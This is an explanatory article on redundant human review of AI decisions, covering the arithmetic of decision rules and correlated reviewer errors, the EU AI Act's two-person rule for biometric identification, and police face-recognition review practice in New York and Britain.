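# Redundant human review of AI decisions where errors are costly or false positives common

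## What redundant review is and what it can do

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people check the system's output and can correct it or decline to act on it. In the simplest arrangement, one person checks each output. For example, a police officer compares a face-recognition match with the photograph, a radiologist studies a spot that a program has marked on a scan, or a programmer reads code that a model has written. In redundant review, two or more people check the same output, and each can find errors the others miss. People usually use it when a wrong decision would do serious harm or be hard to undo, or when the system raises so many false alarms that a single reviewer is bound to accept some of them as real.

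A second reviewer helps only to the extent that her mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Each can catch most of the other's mistakes if they go wrong on different cases, but if they go wrong on the same cases, the second review adds expense without catching those mistakes. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between.

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags or a reviewer wrongly confirms, such as an innocent traveller whom police stop because of a face match. A false negative is a case that the system or the reviewer should have picked out but did not, such as a wanted man who walks past the camera undetected. Extra reviewers can reduce either kind of error, but often increase the other, depending on how the organisation combines their verdicts.

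### From spare parts to second opinions

The theory of redundancy began with machines. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a paper on how to build a working computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the engineering doctrine of redundancy back to that paper, which argued that a system can be more reliable than its parts. If a part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, and a backup fails just as rarely and independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million. Laboratory tests cannot establish a failure rate that low, so, as Downer points out, this calculation also became the way to demonstrate reliability to a regulator. It is valid only if the failures are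 independent.

In 1969 Martin Landau, of the City University of New York, applied the argument to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with an emergency landing he had been through. The airliner had a rudder problem, and the pilot landed it safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and reliable for that reason. Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted no two public offices to do the same job. Landau answered that reliability grows geometrically while the number of duplicate units grows only arithmetically, so the cost of duplication may be quite manageable. The passage appears in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement.

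Another of his arguments bears more directly on review. He wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error at all (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). A lone reviewer is in much the same position, because nothing in her daily work shows her which of her confirmations were wrong. When two reviewers disagree, they know at once that one of them has made a mistake.

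Banks have a similar practice with a somewhat different purpose. The Basel Core Principles, the banking supervision standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include a "four-eyes principle" among a bank's internal controls. It covers segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Much of its purpose is to prevent misuse, such as fraud, embezzlement or unauthorised trading. A second signature deters a dishonest clerk even when the second signatory knows that the clerk has already signed, because the clerk now needs an accomplice. It can add little to accuracy, however, because a colleague can countersign an honest mistake in good faith.

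### One reviewer and a million faces

Suppose a camera system scans 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to people on a watchlist. The base rate, or the share of examined cases that are true matches, is one in 10,000. The system flags 90 of the 100 people on the list and raises a false alert for only about one in a thousand of the others. Since there are 999,900 others, it raises about 1,000 false alerts. Of the about 1,090 total alerts, 90 are correct, or about 8%.

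Most of the alerts are false because listed people are rare in the crowd, not because the system is poorly engineered. If the same crowd held 1,000 listed people instead of 100, the same system would flag 900 of them along with 999 others, and 47% of its alerts would be right. Even at a constant error rate, the share of false alerts rises as the target becomes rarer.

Suppose one reviewer checks the system's alerts, wrongly confirming 10% of the false ones and wrongly rejecting 5% of the true ones. On average, that leaves 100 false confirmations and 85.5 true ones. She raises the share of correct identifications from 8% to 46%, but more than half of the people she confirms are still the wrong people. In a test with equal numbers of true and false matches, about 90% of her confirmations would be right, so an organisation that tested her only that way would overestimate how often her confirmations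 would be right on the job.

She also cannot catch the people the system missed. Ten people on the list are among the 998,910 faces it did not flag, and nobody who reviews only alerts will see them. Adding reviewers behind the system does not help find those ten, whatever rule the reviewers follow.

### How several verdicts become one

With two or more reviewers, an organisation needs a decision rule, a way of turning several verdicts into one. The simple calculation for spare parts gives limited guidance because it counts only one kind of failure, whereas a reviewer can wrongly confirm or wrongly reject. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error in a study of NASA. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, had already modelled the problem with simple algebra. Their example was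 an organisation choosing projects, but the model applies equally well to alerts.

Suppose each reviewer independently confirms a given kind of alert with probability p. If two reviewers must both confirm, the alert survives with probability p². If either one is enough, it survives when the first confirms it, or when the first rejects it and the second confirms it, which gives p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p). For a panel of n reviewers, the probability of exactly j confirmations is C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. If at least k must confirm, the alert's probability of surviving is the sum of these probabilities from j = k to j = n. The calculation must be done separately for false alerts, with p = 0.1, and true alerts, with p = 0.95.

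| Decision rule | False alerts confirmed (of 1,000) | True alerts confirmed (of 90) | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| One reviewer | 100 | 85.5 | 46% |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 10 | 81.2 | 89% |
| Two reviewers, either may confirm | 190 | 89.8 | 32% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 28 | 89.3 | 76% |
| Three reviewers, all must confirm | 1 | 77.2 | 99% |

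Requiring agreement between two reviewers cuts the false confirmations from 100 to 10 and loses about four true ones. Letting either reviewer raise the alarm recovers nearly all the true matches and lets through 190 false ones, almost twice as many as a single reviewer would. So "a second pair of eyes" is not a safeguard against false positives in itself. Under the wrong rule it produces more of them. (The permissive rule can still be sensible where a miss is much the worse error and some cheap later check can sort out the false alarms.)

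The two rules for a pair treat most alerts identically and differ only when the reviewers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between the rules depends on whether a split case is, on average, worth accepting. In the face example, the reviewers split on about 189 alerts, and only 8.6 of those are true matches, fewer than one in twenty. A split alert is therefore less likely to be a true match than an alert nobody has reviewed. Sah and Stiglitz conclude more generally that a second review is worth more when bad cases outnumber good ones by more, and when the loss from accepting a bad case is larger relative to the gain from accepting a good one.

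A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, which neither rule for a pair can achieve. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed this arrangement for computers with three copies of each module. If each copy works with probability R, and the copies fail independently, the majority is right with probability 3R² − 2R³. By this formula, if each reviewer judges 90% of false alerts and 95% of true alerts correctly, the majority judges 97.2% and 99.3% correctly. Lyons and Vanderkulk also note that redundancy makes results worse when R is below 0.5. For example, if each reviewer wrongly confirmed 60% of a batch of false alerts, the majority would confirm 65% of them.

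*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how many members of a larger panel should have to accept a case before it passes. A simple majority is best when reviewers are as likely to accept a bad case as to reject a good one, and when accepting every case without review would produce no net gain or loss on average. A stricter rule becomes more favourable when bad cases dominate and when reviewers accept bad cases more often than they reject good ones. The face example meets both of these conditions, unless missing a listed person is far worse than confirming an innocent one.

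The rules can also be combined. Suppose there are two pairs of reviewers, and an alert gets through if both members of either pair confirm it. By the same algebra, about 20 false alerts and 89.1 true ones get through, which is again better than one reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz prove that with enough layers of this sort an organisation could reach perfect decisions with fallible people, as long as they do better than chance, and that the cost of all those decisions prevents it. In real organisations, another obstacle usually arises first.

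### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Every figure in the table comes from multiplying probabilities, and that is legitimate only if one reviewer's error on an alert makes the other's no more likely. Correlated errors are errors that reviewers tend to make on the same cases. Their effect is easy to calculate for a pair. Score each reviewer 1 when she wrongly confirms a false alert and 0 when she does not. Each score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation between the two scores, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is by definition their covariance divided by that variance, and the covariance is the probability that both are wrong together minus p². Rearranging gives

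P(both wrongly confirm) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

At ρ = 0 the second term vanishes and the formula is p². At ρ = 1 it reduces to p, so the second review adds nothing. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 the result is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, so the pair confirms 55 false alerts instead of 10. Once the first reviewer has wrongly confirmed an alert, the chance that the second does the same is 55%, although her error rate over all false alerts is still 10%. Even at ρ = 0.1, the pair confirms 19 false alerts, nearly double the number under independence. Correlation on the true alerts has a small compensating benefit, since reviewers who wrongly reject the same people lose fewer true matches in total (with ρ = 0.5, the pair confirms 83.4 true matches instead of 81.2).

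Reviewers can make the same mistakes without talking to or copying each other, because some cases are harder than others. If about 182 of the 1,000 false alerts showed lookalikes, whom any reviewer confirms 55% of the time, and no reviewer confirmed the other 818, each reviewer would wrongly confirm 100 alerts, as before. Two reviewers who judged each face independently would jointly confirm 55, because both have trouble with the same 182 faces. Requiring a third reviewer to agree would reduce the number to 30, compared with 1 in the table. Requiring only a majority of three would not help. Each reviewer is wrong more often than right on the lookalikes, so the panel would confirm about 105, slightly more than one person working alone. An organisation that knew only the average error rate of 10% would have expected 28.

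Engineers have often seen redundant parts fail together. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean, which the industry had thought practically impossible, because volcanic ash had clogged them all. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down over a number too large for it to handle and passed control to its backup, which ran identical software and shut down a few milliseconds later. Downer recounts both cases and also describes an airliner whose three engines had nothing in common except the mechanics who serviced them, who had left the seals off the oil lines of all three. Two reviewers can likewise make the same mistake because they work from the same blurred photograph, attended the same training course, or have the same supervisor, who wants the queue cleared by evening.

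Reviewers of AI decisions also share the output they are supposed to check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it against other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction from the system, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. They cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 of its sub-postmasters for embezzlement based on a faulty accounting system. That system did not use AI, but the people who relied on it accepted its errors despite substantial evidence against them. Kahn and colleagues conclude that having a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Adding a second human does not necessarily solve the problem, because if the AI's output leads one reviewer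 towards a mistaken match, it is likely to lead the other towards the same one. This is the kind of error that ρ measures.

Unlike engine parts, people also know about each other. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey start from the standard multiplication, in which a second component cuts a failure rate of one in ten to one in a hundred, and a third cuts it to one in a thousand. They argue that two people who know they share a task don't meet the conditions for this calculation, because each may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Loafing raises p itself, a separate problem from correlated errors. If each reviewer becomes careless enough to wrongly confirm 20% of false alerts, 40 in 1,000 still get past both, even with no correlation.

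Engineers mainly address this by making the duplicates different from each other. Different teams may design the two copies, or the copies may work from different inputs, as when one instrument relies on temperature and the other on pressure. In experiments that Downer reports, such diversity improved safety more than identical copies did, but less than true independence would, since extremes of temperature and pressure, for instance, tend to occur together. In the face example, the nearest equivalent would be to give the second reviewer something other than the same two pictures, such as a travel document or footage from another camera. Having a second person with the same training look at the same screen is closer to the identical copies used in Ariane 5.

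### What the second reviewer knows

Two review designs can follow the same decision rule but require very different amounts of work. If both reviewers look at all 1,090 alerts, they carry out 2,180 reviews. In sequential review, the second reviewer sees only the 185.5 alerts that the first passes on, so the total is about 1,276 reviews, some 40% fewer. Where both must confirm an alert, this reduction appears to have no drawback, since a second opinion cannot reverse the first reviewer's rejection. Sah and Stiglitz make the same comparison between a committee that requires unanimity and a hierarchy in which each level sees only what the level below has approved. The two share an acceptance rule but have different evaluation costs.

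Other rules can also reduce the number of reviews. If either reviewer may confirm an alert, the second needs to see only those the first rejected, for a total of about 1,995 reviews. If three reviewers decide by majority and all of them see every alert, they carry out 3,270 reviews. However, the third cannot change the result once the other two agree, so an organisation can use the third only for arbitration, which means settling disagreements. She would see about 189 alerts, and the total would be 2,369 reviews. The results would be the same, provided that she judges those alerts as she would in ordinary work.

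That proviso is a weak point in all the cheaper designs. A second reviewer who receives only confirmed alerts knows that a colleague has already judged each face a match. If that makes her readier to agree, so that she wrongly confirms 30% of the false alerts that reach her instead of 10%, the pair lets through 30 false alerts instead of 10. If she wrongly confirms 55%, the result is the same as with a correlation of 0.5, even though the faces are the same.

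The usual protection is blind review, in which the reviewer does not know the earlier reviewer's verdict. In a sequential design, hiding the first reviewer's name and verdict is not enough, because the second reviewer sees only the alerts that the first one confirmed. True matches make up 8% of all alerts but 46% of those that reach her, a difference she would notice within a week. Leaning towards confirming would be statistically justified, but the more she relies on the first reviewer's findings, the less her own confirmation adds. Mixing some rejected alerts into her queue would make the queue less of a hint, but it would also bring back some of the reviews that the sequential design was meant to save.

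Strict blind review also hides the AI's verdict, which is even harder because reviewers who see only alerts know that the system found a match in each one. To hide this, the organisation would have to mix in faces that the system did not flag and pay reviewers to check those too.

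## The European Union's two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people can oversee all "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring and credit scoring. Article 14(5) requires redundant review only for systems that identify individuals by their faces or other bodily traits. An organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people have checked it. This two-person rule is already law but will not apply until 2 December 2027, and police and border authorities may be able to avoid it.

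### What Article 14(5) requires

The European Commission's online guide to the Act gives the full text under *Article 14*. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two "natural persons" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both of them must have the competence, training and authority that the task requires. Most of this wording is open to interpretation.

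The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which appear at point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. For example, a camera might search a crowd for people on a watchlist. A sensor that lets an employee through a door is not covered because she knowingly takes part, according to the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's commentary *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes fingerprints, iris patterns, voice, gait and typing rhythm in biometric data. A system that follows someone from camera to camera by their red scarf uses no biometric data, so the rule does not cover it. Annex III also lists emotion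 recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, but these high-risk uses do not require a second reviewer.

Article 5 of the Act bans police from identifying people in real time in publicly accessible places, with some exceptions. The two-person rule therefore concerns the uses that remain legal: live identification under one of those exceptions, searches of recorded footage, and identification by anyone other than the police. Under the draft guidelines, the law firm Arthur Cox notes, human involvement does not affect how the Act classifies a system, so a deployer cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision.

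The rule applies only to matches, so it does nothing for the people the system misses. On its natural reading, it requires both reviewers to confirm a match, which is the stricter of the two decision rules for a pair.

Read literally, however, the sentence sets a minimum number of confirmations and does not mention rejections. Suppose a deployer shows every alert to a team of five and acts whenever any two of them confirm it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false alerts, independently of the others, at least two of the five will confirm about 8% of them, compared with 1% for a fixed pair and 10% for one person working alone. The wording allows this arrangement, though a court might well reject that reading as contrary to the rule's purpose.

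"Separately" is the most important word for whether the reviewers' errors are independent. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required only that two people verify and confirm the match, and legislators added the word later. The Act does not define it. On a weak reading, each reviewer must carry out her own check and record her own verdict, even if she already knows her colleague's. On a strong reading, neither may know the other's verdict, which would make this blind review. Even then, both reviewers would know the AI's verdict, since their task is to verify an identification the system has already made.

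Recital 73, a passage in the Act's preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, somewhat supports the weak reading. Its text, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and suggests that automatic entries in the system's logs could be enough to record the separate verifications. Such entries can show that two users pressed "confirm" at 14:02 and 14:03, but not whether the second user looked at the photographs or had already heard the first user's opinion.

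A "natural person" is a human being rather than a company or other legal entity, so a second algorithm cannot serve as the second reviewer. Under the recital, the two people may come from one organisation or from several, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. The simplest arrangement is therefore an operator and a colleague in the same office. If the operator chose the photograph, ran the search and picked the most likely candidate, only the colleague reviews the match without having helped produce it. A deployer who wanted more independence could send the match to a reviewer in another organisation, but is not required to.

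Competence, training and authority are separate conditions, and authority is easy to overlook. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case where it was missing. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the algorithm, but according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A second adviser in the same office would have been no freer to disagree with the algorithm.

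### The exemption for police and borders

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot decide this for itself, because the exemption depends on a law. But Article 14(5) gives no test for what counts as disproportionate and does not require lawmakers to replace the second reviewer with another safeguard. Recital 73 refers only to the "specificities" of these areas.

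The exemption removes only the second check. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so someone must be able to understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26(10) also requires authorisation for some police searches of recorded material, and the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search.

The argument for an exemption is strongest where time or staff are short. An officer beside a live camera has perhaps a minute before the person in the picture walks out of reach, and a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. The argument is much weaker for a search of last week's footage, where a second review delays the investigation by an hour at most. A false positive in police or border work can also lead to a wrongful arrest. A national law that exempted all police use would remove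 the second check from many of the cases that best fit the recital's reason for requiring it.

It is unclear whether any member state has used the exemption. Article 14(5) does not require governments to report its use, and no government needs the exemption until the rule starts to apply.

### The new date and the missing guidance

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its Article 1(40) postpones the main duties for Annex III systems, including those in Article 14, to 2 December 2027. According to Recital 40, the duties were delayed because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were not ready on time. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the two-person rule.

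It also left many systems to which the rule may never apply. Under Article 1(39), a system that went on the market before the new date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. The date that matters is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. A supermarket chain could therefore install a face-recognition product in 2029 and, if the same model had first gone on sale in early 2027, the Act would not require a second reviewer, though data-protection law might still forbid the project. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

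No official guidance yet explains what separate verification involves. The draft guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and the Commission has promised further guidelines on compliance. The Omnibus still requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the two-person rule, but sets no date for them.

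The draft comes closest to a definition when it discusses a different situation, in which an AI system checks decisions that people have already made. There, a "proper" human review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must weigh the system's result together with the other evidence behind the original decision. If the Commission applied the same standard to face matches, a reviewer who only compared the two pictures might fall short of it. She would also have to consider other evidence, such as where the person was at the time or whether the height is right. That would help make the two reviews less alike, but only if the reviewers did not rely on the same extra evidence.

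Technical standards could also fill the gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions two projects then in progress, one at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and the other for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105. The paper warns that without concrete standards, virtually any form of oversight could pass as compliant. Under the two-person rule, that would include a second reviewer who confirms every identification without checking it.

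### Why two people?

Recital 73 gives a reason for extra care with biometric matches, "the significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match", but does not explain why that care should require a second person. A deployer could also raise the system's threshold for a match, give one reviewer more time, or require other evidence before anyone acts. In 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute noted that legislators had given no reason why two overseers are better than one for biometrics, and suggested a reason of his own.

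Laux bases his argument on democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust democratic governments because elections, courts and divided powers are designed on the assumption that officials may misuse their position. Laux calls for the same "institutionalised distrust" towards the people who oversee AI. These overseers may lack the skill to find errors or have poor incentives, for example because they are tired, hurried or dependent on a client for their next contract.

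He also distinguishes overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers influence the decision before it takes effect, as a doctor does when she decides whether to accept a program's diagnosis. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. Both reviewers under Article 14(5) are first-degree overseers, because the deployer must wait for them before acting. An inspector who later checked the logs to see how often the pair had been wrong would be a second-degree overseer.

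Laux proposes six principles for designing oversight, and expects them to do more for incentives than for competence.

| Principle | What it means for the oversight of AI | Where Laux expects it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | An organisation shows that its overseers are competent and that their oversight works | Competence and incentives, at both degrees |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that developers cannot win them over | Incentives of second-degree overseers, perhaps at some cost to their competence |
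| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so that no single one can misuse the power | Incentives at both degrees; competence only under favourable conditions |
| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies check one another, and none holds all the power | Incentives of second-degree overseers, and possibly their competence |
| Justiciability and accountability | People whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or sue | Competence and incentives, at both degrees |
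| Transparency | Organisations disclose how their oversight works and how well it performs | Competence and incentives, at both degrees |

He treats the two-person rule as a form of collective decision and compares it to a jury. A court uses twelve jurors instead of one partly because a single juror might be corrupt. On this view, the second reviewer guards against a first reviewer who has a grudge, takes a bribe or doesn't bother to look, just as the four-eyes principle in banking guards against a dishonest clerk.

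The reading is plausible for misconduct by individuals. It works less well when the pressure comes from the employer, because recital 73 allows both reviewers to work for the same employer, and they may then have the same incentives. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many went out, and many employees passed them on without proper review. A second employee with the same target would probably have done the same. The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer from another organisation would be a better safeguard against such pressure than a colleague would.

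Laux doubts that the rule can improve accuracy. If that were its aim, he argues, it should require a third person, because a group of two is almost always too small to gain from pooling its members' judgments. His argument is largely consistent with the arithmetic of redundant review once both kinds of error are counted. A pair who must agree let through only a tenth as many false alerts as one reviewer, but they can also wrongly reject more correct matches.

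Suppose each reviewer misjudges a share e of the alerts she sees, whether they are true or false, and that the reviewers' errors are independent. A pair who must both confirm will then wrongly accept e² of the false alerts and wrongly reject 2e − e² of the true ones. If half of all alerts are false, the pair's overall error rate is

½(e²) + ½(2e − e²) = e,

which is exactly the error rate of one person. For every wrong match that the second reviewer prevents, she loses a correct one. A majority of three would misjudge only 2.8% of the alerts when e is 10%. In this balanced case Laux is right, and the pair adds no accuracy overall.

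The result changes when most alerts are false. If f is the share of alerts that are false, adding the second reviewer changes the overall error rate by

e(1 − e)(1 − 2f),

which is negative, an improvement, whenever f is above one half. In the earlier example of a million faces, about 92% of the alerts were false. With e again at 10%, the pair would misjudge about 2.5% of all alerts, compared with 10% for one reviewer and 2.8% for a majority of three. Here the third person would make the result slightly worse. This count also treats a missed suspect and a wrongly accused passer-by as equally serious, whereas recital 73 mentions only the wrong match. On the recital's own terms, then, two people who must agree are a reasonable choice, and most clearly so for live cameras that search large crowds for a few people. Where most of a system's alerts are right, a pair would still reduce wrong matches,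 but would lose more true ones than it saved.

These results depend on the reviewers' errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ for both true and false alerts, the formula gains a factor of (1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the pair in the crowd example misjudges 6.2% of alerts instead of 2.5%, which halves the improvement. Article 14(5)'s only protection against correlated errors is the word "separately", and on the weak reading the second reviewer could still copy the first.

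Article 14(4) also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is likely to affect both reviewers. It requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between the provider's duty to enable awareness and the origin of the bias in the deployer's workplace, where somebody else decides how many alerts a reviewer must clear in an hour. A warning in the user manual that both reviewers read does not change that workload.

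### If people cannot do the job

Ben Green raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them. They follow and ignore algorithms at the wrong times, and they judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. He adds that oversight policies can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. The EDPS similarly warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability.

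The two-person rule could overcome part of this objection. If two reviewers each wrongly confirmed 60% of false alerts and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 36% of them, which is poor but still better than one such reviewer. Over-reliance on the algorithm is a harder problem because it makes both reviewers more likely to make the same mistakes. Experiments on pairs who monitor automated systems are directly relevant to how much of the benefit remains. Green's point about legitimacy may also apply more strongly to two people than to one. A shopper wrongly thrown out of a store will find it harder to contest the match if two trained people have signed it.

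Green proposes instead to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If no evidence existed, the agency would have to run experiments with people and the algorithm together. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A police force, for example, would have to show how many false matches its pairs of officers let through, rather than simply assert that two officers will check each match.

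Laux accepts much of this. His principle of justification adopts Green's demand for evidence, and he agrees that the problem lies in institutional design. He is less certain than Green about the general verdict on human overseers, since researchers still dispute how large the biases are and the results may differ between systems. He also thinks testing has limits, because a test needs an agreed right answer, and people disagree about what that is when oversight is meant to protect fundamental rights or fairness. A score could then create a false sense of certainty, so he would add the other principles, such as appeals and disclosure, to cover what tests cannot measure.

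That reservation matters less for biometric identification than for most high-risk systems. People can disagree about whether it is fair to refuse someone a loan, but there is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person. An organisation could mix pairs of photographs with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary queue and count the false matches that one reviewer confirms and those that both confirm. It could then estimate ρ for its own staff from the two counts. Langer and colleagues contrast such empirical tests with checklists, on which an auditor would only tick off that staff had been trained and that a stop button exists. Checklists are cheaper, and testing takes expertise that small firms often lack. Laux did not think the proposed Act could be read as requiring such tests, but he wanted the technical standards to make organisations disclose how well their overseers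 perform.

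## Police use of face recognition

Police in the United States and Britain, where the EU's two-person rule does not apply, use face recognition mainly to identify people in photographs after a crime. Their own rules usually treat a match as a lead that an investigator must corroborate before making an arrest. In several recent cases, police did not do this properly and arrested the wrong person, even though existing evidence could have ruled that person out. A second reviewer comparing the same two photographs might have caught some of these errors, but a different kind of evidence, such as a phone record or the suspect's height, would have been a better check.

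### From photograph to arrest

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) describes each step of a search in *Facial Recognition* (2026), its policy on the technology. A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect (the "probe image"), such as a still from a shop's security camera, sends it to a specialist unit with a case number. An analyst runs the probe image through software that compares it with the department's arrest and parole photographs and returns a pool of candidates. The analyst then compares each candidate with the probe image, looking at features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. If she settles on a possible match, other analysts review it, the detective runs a background check, and a supervisor decides whether to approve the match. The unit's report includes a warning that the match alone does not justify an arrest, so the detective must find other evidence against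 that person.

On paper, this is more review than the EU's rule requires, since the analyst, at least one colleague and a supervisor all look at the match. But they review it one after another, and the policy does not require anyone to hide the analyst's choice from her colleagues. The reviewers also don't all have to agree, so one objection does not remove a candidate. When they disagree, the supervisor tells staff to continue the investigation.

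The British procedure is shorter. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the system lists the most similar images from a national database of over 16.5 million facial records. An operator verifies the match and passes it to the investigating officers.

### Why somebody always ranks first

Face recognition software sorts photographs by similarity, so it always ranks one first, even if the culprit's photograph is not in the collection. New York's collection contains only photographs of people who have been charged with a crime. If a thief has no record, the search returns the people with records who look most like him.

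A force can set a minimum similarity score, below which the software returns nobody. This works less well in a large database. Suppose that each innocent person's photograph has a probability f of scoring above the minimum by chance, and that the database holds N photographs, none of them the culprit's. If the scores are independent, the software returns Nf innocent people on average, and the chance that it returns at least one is

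1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If f is one in ten million and N is 16.5 million, as in the British database, a search produces an average of 1.65 false matches and has about an 81% chance of producing at least one. With the same minimum score and a database of 100,000 photographs, that chance is 1%.

Most searches produce nothing useful. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reported that 4,006 searches by Police Scotland produced 81 positive matches or leads, about 2%. Some of the other searches probably failed because the picture was poor, not because the person was missing from the database, but the analyst's best answer to most candidate lists is still likely to be "none of these". Suppose 80 of 4,000 lists contain the culprit and the analyst finds him every time. If she also picks an innocent person from 2% of the other 3,920 lists, she produces 78 wrong leads along with the 80 right ones.

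A ranked search also makes reviewers more likely to make the same mistakes. A wrong candidate at the top of the list is probably a close lookalike, because the software picks the most similar face it can find among thousands or millions, and a larger database tends to contain a closer one. Even reviewers who work independently tend to confirm the same lookalikes, as in the earlier example of a million faces.

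### Checks that did not take place

The Department of Investigation, New York City's watchdog, published a report on the NYPD's face recognition searches on 17 November 2026. It found that the police largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The Intelligence Division, whose work includes investigating political activity, ran about a third of its searches without a supervisor's review, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software.

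The number of unchecked searches is less certain. CaraComp puts it at about 8,700, but this seems to be a third of the roughly 26,000 searches that a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran in 2025. Another CaraComp article, *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division.

The same article describes a violation in which investigators searched with public photographs of celebrities as stand-ins for the suspect. More review of the photographs could not have fixed this, because a second analyst could confirm that a candidate looks just like the celebrity even if the candidate had nothing to do with the crime.

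The NYPD also restricts searches outside its own photograph collection. In an August letter alleging violations, the Legal Aid Society (2025) quoted the rule then in force, which let any one of three senior officials approve such a search. The 2026 policy lists the same three officials but joins them with "and" instead of "or", so read literally, it requires all three to approve. The department may not have intended this change.

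In England and Wales, inspectors were more concerned with what investigators did after receiving a match. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, reported in November 2026 on searches of recorded images. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. Some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately. Inspectors also found that users had submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces, and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian article that reported these findings. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026)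 reports 291,341 searches by UK police.

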